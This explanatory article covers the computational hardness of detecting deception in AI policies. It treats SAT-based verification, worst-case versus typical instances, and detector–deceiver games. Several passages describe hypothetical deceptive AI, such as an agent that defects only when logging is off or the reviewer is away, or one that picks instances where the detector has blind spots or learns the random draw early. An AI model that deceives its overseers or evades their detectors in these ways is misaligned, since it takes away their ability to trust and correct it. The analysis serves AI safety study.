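# Worst-case hardness in deception detection when the deceiver chooses the instance

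## Deception detection as a computational problem

Deception detection is the task of deciding whether an agent, human or artificial, is misleading the people who rely on it. As a computational problem, it raises the questions of whether any procedure always gets the answer right and whether such a procedure can finish in a reasonable time. Several theorems show that certain formal versions of the task are NP-hard, which roughly means that no fast method is likely to solve every case, or undecidable, which means that no method solves every case. Researchers disagree about what these results imply for detection in practice, and much of the disagreement is about who or what selects the cases that a detector has to handle.

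### Detectors, instances and errors

A detector is any procedure that takes a single case, called an instance, and labels it "deceptive", "honest" or "unresolved". It may be a program, a team of auditors or a second AI model. The deceiver is an agent that gains when the detector labels a deceptive instance "honest", an error called a missed deception. The opposite error, labeling an honest instance "deceptive", is a false alarm. A label of "unresolved" is neither error, but someone must then hold the instance back or examine it again.

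A sound detector never clears a deceptive instance, though it may fail to clear honest ones. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a detector that always returns "unresolved" is sound but useless. It is harder to build a sound detector that also clears a good share of honest instances.

The instance may be an agent's policy, a transcript or a single output. A policy is the rule that determines what the agent does in every situation it could meet, and there may be far too many situations to test. A transcript records what the agent did over some period. Given a clear list of forbidden actions, a detector can find any violation by reading the transcript once, but the transcript covers only the situations that came up. A single output, such as a plan, an answer or a piece of code, can be the easiest of the three to check, but a program poses the same problem as a policy because it may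 behave well on most inputs and badly on a few.

Any theorem about deception also requires a definition of it. In *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022) note that no definition is universally accepted, and propose one that does not refer to beliefs. In their main example, an AI is aligned or unaligned with equal probability, and a human who cannot see which must decide whether to shut it down. The AI gains or loses 1 point depending on whether its behaviour suits its type, and 10 points depending on whether it stays on. The AI's best strategy is then always to help, and in the equilibrium they study, the human never shuts it down. A human who could see the AI's type would shut it down if it were unaligned, and this difference in the human's behaviour indicates the AI's incentive to deceive. Ward and colleagues prove nothing about how hard such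 an incentive is to detect.

### A policy written as a circuit

A cruder definition is enough to show where the computational trouble starts. Take an agent that presents itself as cooperative. It reads n yes/no facts about its situation and then either defects or cooperates. Its policy is a logical circuit, an arrangement of "and", "or" and "not" gates with n facts going in and one decision coming out. Count the policy as deceptive if it defects in at least one situation. With three facts, the agent might defect exactly when the following holds:

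(x1 or x2) and (not x1 or x3) and (not x2 or not x3)

Let x1 stand for "logging is off", x2 for "the reviewer is away" and x3 for "the account is new". There are eight possible situations. The first condition fails in the two where logging is on and the reviewer is present. The second fails in the two where logging is off and the account is old, and the third in the two where the reviewer is away and the account is new. These six do not overlap, so the agent defects in the remaining two. In one, logging is off, the reviewer is present and the account is new. In the other, logging is on, the reviewer is away and the account is old.

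Three yes-or-no facts produce eight situations, which a person can check by hand in a minute. Each further fact doubles the number, so 100 facts produce 2^100 situations, or about 1.3 × 10^30. A machine checking a billion situations per second would need about 40 trillion years. Random spot checks help little if the policy defects rarely. If it defects in only one of those situations, a million random trials would find the defection with a probability of about 8 in 10^25.

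Exhaustive search is the most obvious method, and complexity theory studies whether better ones exist. Theorists call an algorithm efficient, or polynomial-time, if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the instance's size n, such as n^2 or n^3. They call it inefficient if the time grows exponentially, like 2^n. Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, admits that this distinction is open to objection, since an algorithm taking 1.00000001^n steps would be much faster in practice than one taking n^10000. But the distinction has matched practical speed so often that theorists have become comfortable with it.

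NP is the class of yes/no questions whose "yes" answers have evidence that an efficient algorithm can check. "Does it ever defect?" belongs to NP because an accuser can name one situation, and a single run of the circuit shows whether it defects there. Finding that situation may be much harder than checking it. P is the class of problems that polynomial-time algorithms can solve, and the P versus NP problem is whether every question in NP is also in P. Nobody has proved that the two classes differ, but nearly all theorists assume they do.

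SAT, short for satisfiability, is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true. Deciding whether the rule above ever defects is the same problem as SAT. A reduction is an efficient algorithm that turns every instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. If the second problem has a fast algorithm, then so does the first, because we can convert any instance of the first and solve the result. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. SAT is NP-complete.

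Deciding whether an agent, given as a circuit, ever defects is at least as hard as SAT. Given any Boolean formula, one can build an agent that defects on exactly the inputs that make the formula true. A detector that answered quickly and correctly for every circuit would therefore give a fast algorithm for SAT, and so for every problem in NP.

The complementary question, "Does the policy never defect?", is coNP-complete. This means that it belongs to coNP, the class of questions whose "no" answers have evidence that an efficient algorithm can check, and that every other question in coNP reduces to it. A single defecting situation refutes the claim that a policy is clean, but no known kind of short proof confirms the claim for every clean policy, and most theorists doubt that one exists. If P and NP differ, every efficient detector for circuit policies fails on some of them, by missing a deception,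 raising a false alarm or returning "unresolved". If such a detector is also sound, it must withhold clearance from some honest policies.

All this applies to circuits as a class, and particular circuits may be easy. The sample rule is easy because each of its conditions has two terms, and efficient algorithms exist for such formulas regardless of the number of variables. The problem becomes hard with three terms per condition, a version called 3-SAT, though SAT solvers can still solve many very large formulas of this kind.

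Undecidability is a stronger condition than NP-hardness. If a problem is undecidable, no algorithm answers correctly on every instance, however long it runs. This cannot happen for a circuit with n inputs, because the circuit can face only finitely many situations. Aaronson illustrates the difference using mathematical proof. No algorithm can decide, for every statement, whether it is provable in a standard formal system. A computer can decide whether a proof of at most n symbols exists by searching all 2^n candidates, but for n = 1000 the universe would decay into black holes and radiation before the search finished.

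Undecidability arises in deception detection when the instance is a general program, which may run forever or accept inputs of any length. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) considers a "universal alignment verifier" in this setting, an algorithm that would take any program and decide whether the function the program computes belongs to a stated set of safe functions. For much of the argument, one violation on one input excludes a program from the set. The classic proof that no such algorithm exists builds a program that does the opposite of whatever the verifier predicts.

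### What the published theorems prove

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett, Dill and colleagues, 2017) took the question from circuits to neural networks made of ReLU nodes, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. The paper proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input to such a network satisfies a given set of linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs, such as "the first input lies between 0 and 1" and "the output is at least 3".

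The proof is a reduction from 3-SAT, which the three-fact agent can illustrate. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "not x" becomes 1 − x. The condition "x1 or x2" becomes 1 − max(0, 1 − x1 − x2), which equals 1 if at least one fact is true and 0 if neither is. A ReLU node computes this kind of maximum. Converting the other two conditions the same way and adding the three results gives 3 in the two situations where the agent defects and 2 in the other six. Asking whether this network can output 3 is therefore equivalent to the earlier question about the circuit, in a form that a network verifier would have to answer.

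Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, pointed out a gap in the published proof of membership in NP. Membership requires evidence of manageable size, but the inputs here are real numbers, and Katz and colleagues gave no bound on how many digits such a number might need. The proof of hardness also fails for real numbers. It has to force each input close to 0 or 1, and the condition meant to ensure this is that max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) lies between 0 and a very small number ε. But x = 1/2 gives 0, so the condition doesn't exclude the values it should. Sälzer and Lange repaired both halves of the proof, so the theorem stands. They also showed that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output, but can be solved in polynomial time if the number of nonlinear nodes stays below a fixed bound.

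Katz and colleagues wrote their paper to present a verifier, which worked on networks of some practical interest. They ran it on 45 networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with 300 ReLU nodes in six hidden layers, which is small by today's standards.

Since each node is either on or off, a naive search could have to check 2^300 combinations. The verifier proved one safety property for 41 of the networks, using about 1.5 million case splits and 110 hours of computation, and ran out of time on the other four.

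The known result is worse for transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) study an idealised version in which each position attends to exactly one other position. They prove that deciding whether such a transformer accepts any input at all is EXPSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem solvable with exponential memory. Deciding whether two such transformers accept the same inputs is equally hard. EXPSPACE contains all of NP and provably contains problems with no polynomial-time algorithm, so neither problem can be solved in polynomial time even if P equals NP.

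The problem is hard because a fairly small transformer can check the workings of an enormous counter. Bergsträßer and colleagues construct transformers whose size grows only polynomially in n but whose shortest accepted input has at least 2^(2^n) symbols. For n = 10, that is more than 10^308. If "accepts" means "defects", such a transformer is a policy that defects only on inputs too long for anyone to type. If input length has a modest cap, the evidence of defection is again a short input that one run can check, and the question is back in NP. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for classes of transformer that cannot encode such counters. They also leave open how far their succinctness results extend to softmax attention, the kind that deployed models use.

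Theorems about strategies in games vary even more in scope. Dima (2023), in *Computationally Feasible Strategies*, shows that it is undecidable, even for severely restricted inputs, whether a group of agents has a strategy that guarantees a stated goal and takes the form of a program with limited resources. This result is not specific to deception. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) is closer to the topic. It claims that identifying manipulating coalitions of three or more agents from their observed behaviour is NP-hard. The preprint also gives a polynomial-time bound for games in which a quantity named the Strategic Manipulation Dimension is small. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (2026) concerns the difficulty of the deceiver's own task. Even approximating the best deceptive sequence of actions is NP-hard against an opponent who follows one particular learning rule.

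A hardness theorem for a formal model of deception covers only that model. Applying it to a real agent requires a separate argument that the agent's possible policies include the hard instances and that the detector needs to solve the problem in the theorem. In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) draws too broad a conclusion from a hardness result. Yao counts a policy as perfectly safe only if it does no harm on any input, and claims that verifying safety is coNP-complete, which is plausible given the circuit example. The preprint then concludes that perfect AI safety through machine learning is logically impossible. This doesn't follow from coNP-completeness, because a perfectly safe policy may exist, and may even be easy to verify, while the general verification problem stays hard.

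Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, draws on several of these theorems and grants that, as worst-case results, they do not imply that every restricted system is hard to verify. He still considers worst-case analysis appropriate for anyone who wants a general guarantee, because such a guarantee must also hold in rare and difficult cases. Both points have advocates in the dispute over deception detection.

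Critics of the hardness results argue that a worst-case theorem proves only that some hard instances exist, and these may be rare. They argue that typical instances are easy, as the success of SAT solvers suggests, so a detector can do well in practice. Defenders reply that the deceiver picks the instance and gains by picking one on which the detector fails, so the detector will face a hard instance even if such instances are rare.

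## The argument that typical instances are easy

The critics' case against the hardness theorems has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If detecting deception is NP-hard and P differs from NP, every efficient detector fails on some instances, but those instances may be rare.
2. SAT is NP-hard too, and SAT solvers handle most of the instances that people meet in practice.
3. The instances that a deception detector will meet resemble those practical SAT instances.
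4. NP-hardness therefore gives little reason to expect deception detectors to fail in practice.

The first premise follows from the definition of NP-hardness. *NP-hard problems aren't always hard* points out that the theory "tells us nothing about how common the worst cases are". The essay's main example is cryptography, which needs problems that are hard on almost every instance. NP-hardness doesn't guarantee that, and the problems cryptographers rely on, such as factoring large numbers, mostly aren't known to be NP-hard. Critics can argue that if an NP-hardness theorem can't guarantee that a message stays secret, it can't guarantee that a deceptive agent stays hidden either.

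The critics get some further support from the hardness proofs, which rely on agents built to encode hard formulas. Developers don't train agents to do that, and an agent trained to drive a car or answer questions may never come close to doing so by accident.

### Complexity limits and AI in general

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern uses the first two premises against a different claim, that AI can't become much more capable than people because most interesting tasks are NP-hard. Gwern replies that the theorems concern exact, fully general solutions in the worst case, which real tasks seldom require. For example, the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a set of cities, is NP-hard, yet researchers have solved instances with up to 85,900 cities exactly. They also found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that is within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length.

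Some of these ways around hardness are of little use to a detector. A tour that is 0.05% too long is nearly as good as the best one, but a policy that is harmless in all but 0.05% of situations may defect in the situations that matter. Gwern also mentions randomised algorithms, whose errors shrink with repeated runs. Repetition helps when each run has a fair chance of finding the right answer, which random spot checks of the 100-fact agent described earlier don't have. The point about average-case behaviour carries over best from Gwern's list, and SAT solvers are the main evidence for it.

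Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, argues in *Rethinking Heuristica* (2024), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that people can now solve the NP problems that come up in practice, yet cryptography remains unharmed. Cryptography requires problems that are hard on average, so we can't be living in "Heuristica", one of five possible worlds that Russell Impagliazzo described in 1995, where all NP problems are easy on average. Fortnow infers that being solvable in practice differs from being easy on average, and admits that he has no mathematical definition of "solvable in practice". He also reports a suggestion from SAT solver researchers that "problems designed to be hard are the ones that are hard".

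*SAT Solvers* (Lipton, 2009) reports an earlier, stronger version of the second premise. According to Lipton, Ed Clarke, a Turing Award winner known for hardware verification, and others told a workshop that solvers easily handle all the SAT instances that arise naturally. The critics' argument needs only the weaker claim that hard instances are rare among those a detector will actually encounter.

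### How a SAT solver works

Most modern solvers use a method called conflict-driven clause learning, or CDCL. The solver starts from a list of conditions that must all hold. Each condition, called a clause, consists of variables or negated variables joined by "or", as in the rule of the three-fact agent. The solver guesses a value for one variable, works out which other values the guess forces, and guesses again. When the forced values contradict each other, it adds a new clause that records the cause and returns to an earlier guess. Suppose a formula contains these four clauses among many others:

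(not x1 or x2)

(not x3 or x4)

(not x5 or x6)

(not x2 or not x5 or not x6)

The solver guesses that x1 is true. It must then set x2 to true to satisfy the first clause. This step is called unit propagation, and it applies whenever every term but one in a clause is false, since the remaining term must then be true. Next the solver guesses that x3 is true, which forces x4 to be true. Then it guesses that x5 is true. Now the third clause requires x6 to be true and the fourth requires it to be false, which is a conflict.

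A CDCL solver traces the conflict back to its causes, whereas a simpler solver would just reverse its most recent guess. The value of x5 forced x6 to be true, and the values of x2 and x5 together forced it to be false. So x2 and x5 can't both be true, and the solver adds the clause (not x2 or not x5) to the formula. Because the guess about x3 had nothing to do with the conflict, the solver jumps back past it to the point where x2 received its value, and there the new clause forces x5 to be false. This is called backjumping. The new clause also keeps the solver from reaching the same dead end later under different values of the other variables. It rules out every assignment in which x2 and x5 are both true, which is a quarter of all assignments.

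The search ends with a satisfying assignment if every variable has a value and every clause holds. When the formula describes an agent's policy, this assignment represents a situation in which the agent defects. If a conflict remains and there are no guesses left to undo, no satisfying assignment exists, so the agent never defects. If the solver runs out of time first, a detector built on it would have to return "unresolved". The claim that typical instances are easy means that such a detector would rarely return that answer. Its other answers would be correct as long as the solver has no bugs and the formula describes the policy correctly.

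### How well solvers do

Buss (2018), in *(Un)Reasonable (In)Effectiveness*, says that practical solvers almost routinely solve formulas with hundreds of thousands or millions of variables. A formula with a million variables has 2^1,000,000 possible assignments, a number with about 300,000 digits, so the solver must rule out nearly all of them without checking them individually.

The annual SAT Competition provides more systematic figures. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the main track had 400 formulas. The best sequential solver, which runs on a single processor core, solved 327 of them (82%) with a limit of 5,000 seconds per formula. The best parallel solver solved 337 (84%) with a limit of 1,000 seconds per formula. If a solver answered that a formula had no satisfying assignment, the answer counted only if a separate program could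 verify the solver's proof.

*Our FLoC 2026* (2026), by the research group SAtRes, lists the winning totals for the 2026 SAT Competition. The best sequential solver solved 276 formulas, the best solver on 32 cores solved 300, and a solver on 800 cores solved 301. The organisers had planned for 300 to 600 formulas, according to SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*, so the sequential winner's share could be anywhere from 46% to 92%. With 800 cores and 200 seconds, the largest system could use 160,000 core-seconds on each formula, 32 times the sequential limit, yet it solved only 25 more. Solvers lose some efficiency when they divide work among cores, but most of the formulas still unsolved seem to need far more computation than even the largest system could provide.

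These percentages don't measure the share of practical formulas that solvers can handle, because the competition filters its formulas. According to SAT Competition's *Benchmarks*, the competition asks each team in the main track for 20 new formulas. At least 10 must take MiniSat, an older solver, more than a minute to solve and take the team's own solver no more than an hour. This rule screens out many trivial formulas, which may make up most of ordinary use, and many hopelessly hard ones, so the true share could be higher or lower than 82%. A commenter on Fortnow's post adds that solvers often fail in practice and that people tend not to publish the failures.

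### Why industrial formulas yield

If researchers knew which property makes industrial formulas easy, they could check whether detection instances have it too. Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh (2026), in *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers*, review several candidates and find none adequate. One is small width, meaning roughly that the formula's variables and clauses are connected in a nearly linear or tree-like pattern. Formulas of small width are provably easy, but solvers also handle many industrial formulas of large width. Another is a small backdoor, meaning a small set of variables whose values, once fixed, make the rest of the formula easy. Industrial formulas often have large backdoors, and backdoor size correlates only weakly with solving time.

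A third candidate is community structure, in which the variables form clusters with few links between them. Industrial formulas tend to have it, and it correlates with solver performance. But *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* (2016) proves that SAT remains NP-hard when restricted to formulas with good community structure. A detection instance could therefore have the same community structure as an industrial formula and still be intractable.

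In *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how solving time grows with formula size in 766 families of SAT formulas, each built from one hardware design. Each formula encodes whether the circuit can first reach a forbidden state at step K, and the formulas get larger as K rises from 1 to 100. Solving time grew roughly in proportion to size in 333 families, polynomially but faster than that in 268, and exponentially in 148. The remaining 17 had too few data points to classify.

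About one family in five showed exponential growth, even among formulas that come from real hardware. The labels depend on fitting curves to a limited range of sizes, and the researchers had switched off some of the solver's usual simplifications, including the routine deletion of old learned clauses. Turning deletion back on left the label unchanged in 730 of the 766 families. Clause learning itself mattered more, since an older type of solver without it scaled linearly on only 169 families and exponentially on 236.

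The easy and hard families looked alike by the older measures. They had similar ratios of clauses to variables and similarly strong community structure, and all had small width. Zhang and colleagues favour a newer explanation that Singh and colleagues call a proofdoor. Suppose one can cut an unsatisfiable formula into k chunks and work through them in order, carrying forward only a short summary of what the earlier chunks imply about the variables they share with later ones. Let c be the largest number of clauses in a summary, w the largest width of a chunk, and s the largest number of clauses from the previous summary that any one clause in the next depends on. Singh and colleagues prove that a formula with n variables then has a proof of unsatisfiability of size at most proportional to

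n × 3^(w+s) × k × c

The term 3^(w+s) can grow exponentially, but it stays polynomial in n if w and s grow no faster than log n. For example, if k and c equal n and w + s equals log2 n, the bound is about n^4.6.

In the experiments, linear families usually had small summaries, and the solver usually derived them in the expected order. In exponential families, the computed summaries grew exponentially, but many computations timed out and a smaller set of summaries may exist. The theorem assumes an idealised solver that makes good guesses, and finding the best proofdoor is NP-hard. Singh and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can decide for every formula family whether it has polynomial-size proofs. The proofdoor is a promising explanation of why some circuit formulas are easy, but it gives no general test for whether a formula will be easy.

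Zhang and colleagues also shuffled the clauses of formulas from the linear families and the terms within each clause, and occasionally swapped a variable with its negation throughout a formula. These changes leave the underlying problem the same, but solving time rose by 738% on average. Industrial formulas are evidently easy partly because of the order in which engineers' tools write them.

### Where the same solvers fail

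Random formulas can be too hard for CDCL solvers at much smaller sizes. In a random 3-SAT formula with n variables and m clauses, each clause contains three randomly chosen variables, each negated with probability one half. Any given assignment satisfies a clause with probability 7/8, so the expected number of satisfying assignments is 2^n × (7/8)^m. This falls below 1 once there are more than about 5.19 clauses per variable, and above that ratio large formulas are almost never satisfiable.

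The actual change comes earlier, at about 4.27 clauses per variable. Large formulas below this ratio are nearly always satisfiable, and those above it are nearly always unsatisfiable. Singh and colleagues note that solving times peak near this threshold. Well below it, formulas have so many solutions that a solver soon finds one. Well above it, the clauses are so restrictive that bad guesses quickly lead to contradictions. Near the threshold, a guess may fail only after a long search, and a formula with several hundred variables can take longer to solve than an industrial one with a million.

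Some local search programs, which start with a random assignment and flip one variable at a time to satisfy more clauses, sometimes find solutions that CDCL solvers miss. But they can't prove that no solution exists, so a detector that relied on one could catch some deceptive agents but could never clear an honest one.

Pigeonhole formulas are hard for a different reason, and their hardness has been proved. Each formula encodes the claim that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with no two sharing a hole. For ten holes this takes 110 variables, one for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole, and 561 clauses, of which 11 require each pigeon to have a hole and 550 prevent any two from sharing one. A person sees at once that the claim is false, but Armin Haken proved in 1985, as Buss recounts, that any resolution proof of this has size exponential in n.

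Resolution has a single rule, which derives "A or B" from "A or x" and "B or not x". A CDCL solver applies this rule whenever it learns a clause. In the earlier example, resolving the third and fourth clauses on x6 gives (not x2 or not x5). When a solver reports that a formula is unsatisfiable, its learned clauses therefore contain a resolution proof, and it has run for at least as long as it takes to produce that proof. If every resolution proof for a formula is exponentially long, the solver takes exponential time on it, however well it guesses.

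Haken's theorem applies only to solvers that use resolution alone. The pigeons in the pigeonhole formula are interchangeable, and a program that detects this can make the formula much easier to solve by adding clauses that fix an order among them. According to SAtRes, both the sequential and the parallel winner in 2026 used Satsuma, a tool of this kind, before starting the search. A detector's designers can likewise add new forms of reasoning for known hard families.

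Pigeonhole formulas are also unsatisfiable, which corresponds to an agent that never defects. Haken's theorem therefore directly shows only that a CDCL-based detector may be unable to clear certain honest agents. A deceptive policy gives a satisfiable formula, and the lower bound applies there only indirectly, when an early wrong guess leaves the solver with a pigeonhole-like remainder to refute. To be sure of escaping detection, a deceiver would need satisfiable formulas whose solutions are hard to find. Buss notes that researchers conjecture that these exist, for example among formulas whose solutions give an input that a one-way function maps to a stated output.

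### Whether detection instances resemble industrial ones

The critics' third premise has much less evidence behind it than the second. "Typical" means nothing without a distribution, which specifies which instances occur and how often. Even for SAT, whether typical instances are easy depends on the distribution. Most random 3-SAT formulas with two clauses per variable are easy, while most large ones with 4.27 are hard. *NP-hard problems aren't always hard* claims that a huge proportion of randomly generated SAT problems are easy, but that proportion depends on how the problems are generated. The distribution also matters for undecidable problems, since an algorithm can decide halting for most programs under some ways of drawing them. No one has established a distribution over agents' policies that would give "typical" a meaning for them.

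Industrial SAT formulas also come from engineers who want the solver to succeed. If a check takes too long, an engineer can rewrite the formula, look fewer steps ahead, or divide the circuit into parts. Another commenter on Fortnow's post says that it is easy to write small formulas that defeat every solver, but that people with real problems avoid such patterns, so the programmers who build solvers have no reason to deal with them. Solvers succeed partly because of this cooperation, and one can't assume they will succeed without it.

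A critic could answer that AI developers want to know whether their agent is safe and, like chip designers, could choose designs that are easy to check. This is probably the best defence of the third premise. It is plausible for systems built with verification in mind, but less so for current language models, which developers train mainly for performance. The small aircraft networks that Katz and colleagues checked are a closer comparison to these models than hardware circuits are. Nobody had designed those networks to resist checking, and the verifier still ran out of time on a few of them.

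The analogy with industrial SAT is weakest if the agent itself influences the instance and gains when the detector fails. Gwern concedes a similar point about sorting algorithms. Quicksort takes about n × log n steps on most lists of n items but about n^2 on the worst ones. For a million items, that is roughly 20 million steps versus a trillion. Programmers usually prefer quicksort because it is fast on ordinary lists. But Gwern notes that an attacker who can supply the worst lists can use them to overload a server, and that merge sort, though usually slower, has a much better worst case.

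## The reply that the deceiver chooses the instance

Defenders of the hardness theorems reply that a deceiver is like the attacker who overloads a server with badly ordered lists. Such lists are rare among ordinary ones, but the attacker chooses which lists to send. The essay *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* makes nearly the same argument. It describes an AI with bad aims whose proposed actions are checked for hidden traps by ten smart people. The essay argues that the AI will probably find something harmful that all ten miss, even if only a small fraction of possible actions would be disastrous.

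The reply needs four premises to reach its conclusion:

1. The deceiver gains if the detector clears a deceptive instance, and it chooses instances accordingly.
2. The deceiver knows enough about the detector to predict where it fails.
3. With the time and computing power it has, the deceiver can find or build an instance on which the detector fails.
4. That instance still serves the deceiver's purpose.
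5. The detector will therefore meet instances on which it fails, however rare they are among typical ones.

None of the four premises follows from NP-hardness, so a critic can accept the hardness theorems and still reject the reply.

One objection to the first premise is that nothing selects instances for their ability to fool the detector. This is most plausible when the instance is a whole policy. An agent picks its own plans and answers, but a training process produces its policy, usually by adjusting the agent in small steps to improve its score. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* grants that this process isn't trying to harm anyone. If half the policies it might find were safe, there would be a 50% chance of getting a safe one, so what matters about dangerous policies is how common they are. The post *training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* reports that many alignment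 researchers doubt the need for security-style thinking because they see no adversary, and answers that one can still model training as an adversarial process. Developers can also favour policies that the detector misses, even unintentionally, if they retrain every agent it flags and keep the first one it clears.

Secrecy and randomisation weaken the second premise, since a deceiver that can't predict the detector has to guess. Limits on computing power weaken the third. In *Deception through Half-Truths* (2019), an adversary hides some facts about the world from an unsuspecting decision-maker, which can sometimes make the decision-maker's beliefs arbitrarily wrong. Choosing what to hide is NP-hard in general, even approximately, but takes only polynomial time if the world changes according to linear rules. The difficulty of deceiving well therefore depends on the setting, as the difficulty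 of detection does.

The fourth premise fails if an instance fools the detector but doesn't benefit the deceiver, as with the transformers that defect only on inputs too long to type.

### A game between detector and deceiver

If all four premises hold, a zero-sum game shows how much damage the deceiver can do. The developer picks a detector, and the deceiver picks a deceptive instance. The payoff is the probability that the detector catches the instance, which the developer wants to raise and the deceiver wants to lower.

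Let there be two detectors, D1 and D2, and two families of deceptive instances, A and B, with these catch rates:

| | Family A | Family B |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | 100% | 0% |
| D2 | 50% | 100% |

If 99% of deceptions belong to family A when nobody selects the instances, D1 catches 99% of all deceptions and D2 catches 50.5%. A developer who tested both on typical cases would deploy D1. A deceiver that knew this would send only instances from family B, and D1 would catch none of them.

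The developer could catch everything by running both detectors on every instance, but suppose the budget allows only one per instance. The developer can then choose at random, running D1 with probability p and D2 otherwise. The catch rate is p + (1 − p)/2 on family A and 1 − p on family B. Both rates equal 2/3 when p = 1/3, so this choice guarantees a catch rate of 2/3 whatever the deceiver sends. Any other value of p guarantees less, because it lowers the rate on one of the families.

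The random choice that gives this guarantee also catches only 2/3 of deceptions on the typical mixture, whereas D1 alone catches 99%. A developer who is sure that nobody is choosing the instances would therefore do better with D1.

The deceiver can randomise too. If it sends family A two-thirds of the time and family B otherwise, D1 catches 2/3 of its instances. D2 catches half of the A instances and all the B instances, which also comes to 2/3. Against this mixture, no choice of detector does better than 2/3, which is the rate the developer can guarantee.

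Andrew Yao, a computer scientist and not the Yao who wrote *The Alignment Trap*, observed in 1977 that the two figures always agree in games of this kind. Let M(d, x) be the probability that detector d catches instance x, and let there be finitely many of each. Let p be a probability distribution over detectors and q one over instances. Yao's minimax principle then takes this form:

max over p of min over x of Σ p(d) M(d, x) = min over q of max over d of Σ q(x) M(d, x)

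The sum on the left is over detectors, and the sum on the right is over instances. The left side is the worst-case guarantee of the best randomised detector. The right side is the average catch rate of the best single detector when the deceiver chooses the distribution of instances that makes this rate lowest. The principle therefore implies that some distribution makes the average case as bad as the worst case.

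The easy part of the proof is showing that the left side is never larger than the right. For any p and q, the developer's catch rate on the worst instance can't exceed the average rate over q, and that average can't exceed the rate of the best single detector against q. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that the two sides are equal.

If a typical instance is one drawn from the distribution that the deceiver picked, the typical case may be the worst case. This undermines the critics' premise that detection instances will resemble practical SAT instances, but only if the deceiver can produce the distribution that the principle describes.

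### Blind spots and hard problems

If there is also a family C that no feasible detector catches, the developer's guarantee falls from 2/3 to 0, because the deceiver can send family C every time. Randomising among detectors doesn't help, because they all miss family C. But if family C makes up 0.1% of typical deceptions and family A makes up 98.9%, D1 still catches 98.9% on a typical sample.

Only family C represents computational hardness. D1 misses family B because of a blind spot that another computationally feasible detector doesn't share. Randomising between detectors helps with blind spots to the extent that they differ from one detector to another. It helps only partly here because D2 is also weak on family A.

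The example needs two assumptions to rule out trivial detectors. First, the developer must need a detector that clears most honest instances, because one that labelled everything "deceptive" would catch every member of family C. Family C is then hard because detectors can't efficiently tell its members from certain honest instances. Second, if the deceiver had only a few instances to offer, a detector could catch them by storing a list of known members, so the family must be large enough for the deceiver to keep producing members that no list contains.

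NP-hardness alone doesn't show that such a family exists, because different detectors may fail on different instances, as D1 and D2 do. Family C exists only if a single distribution of instances defeats every detector that is feasible to run. By Yao's principle, if every randomised choice of detectors has some instance on which it does badly, there is a single distribution on which all the detectors do badly.

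An attack on a real detector usually reveals a blind spot. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by the research organisation FAR.AI, warns that worst-case robustness may continue to lag behind average performance, since even superhuman game-playing systems have proved highly vulnerable to attack. Such failures support the reply whether or not the problem is hard, but they can't establish hardness, because another computationally feasible method might catch the same attack.

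To exploit D1's blind spot, the deceiver also has to know that D1 is probably in use. The second premise assumes much less knowledge, because a deceiver that can exploit hardness by producing members of family C doesn't need to know which computationally feasible detector it faces.

### Who moves first

If neither player may randomise, the order of moves matters. A developer who must announce a detector first should choose D2, because the deceiver will respond with family A and D2 will catch half of it. If the deceiver must commit first, the developer can pick the matching detector and catch everything.

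Randomising removes this advantage. In *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, Lipton and Young describe the minimax theorem as showing that a player loses nothing by going first and revealing its probabilities. The developer can therefore publish the detectors and the one-in-three rule and still catch 2/3 of deceptions.

The outcome of each random draw has to stay secret until the deceiver has committed to an instance. If the deceiver learns it earlier, it will send family B against D1 and family A against D2. The catch rate then falls to 1/3, below the 1/2 that D2 alone would guarantee. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, describes this kind of leak on public transport in Munich. In his model, inspectors should check each passenger with a probability equal to the fare divided by the fine, or one passenger in 20 if the fare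 is 3 euros and the fine is 60 euros. In practice, he says, habitual fare dodgers often recognise the inspectors before the check begins.

Hiding the detectors themselves may also help, but relying on secrecy is risky. A developer who deploys D1 alone because deceivers don't know about it will catch nothing from family B once the deceivers find out. The 2/3 guarantee holds whether or not deceivers know about the detectors.

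Airport security raises the same question about what an attacker can see. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, discuss software that randomised police checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles airport on the assumption that attackers would observe the pattern and choose the best response. But attackers may be unable to observe it, for example when officers work undercover. In a zero-sum game, the defender's best strategy is the same whether or not attackers can observe the pattern. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that this also holds in many other security games, provided that the attacker hits only one target and the defender can assign a patrol to any part of its usual route.

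Detecting deception is rarely an exactly zero-sum game, because a missed deception may harm the developer far more than it helps the deceiver, and a false alarm may hurt both. A player can then gain by announcing its strategy. In one small game from Korzhyk and colleagues, the first player receives 1 if both players move at once, but 2.5 if it publicly commits to a 50–50 mixture.

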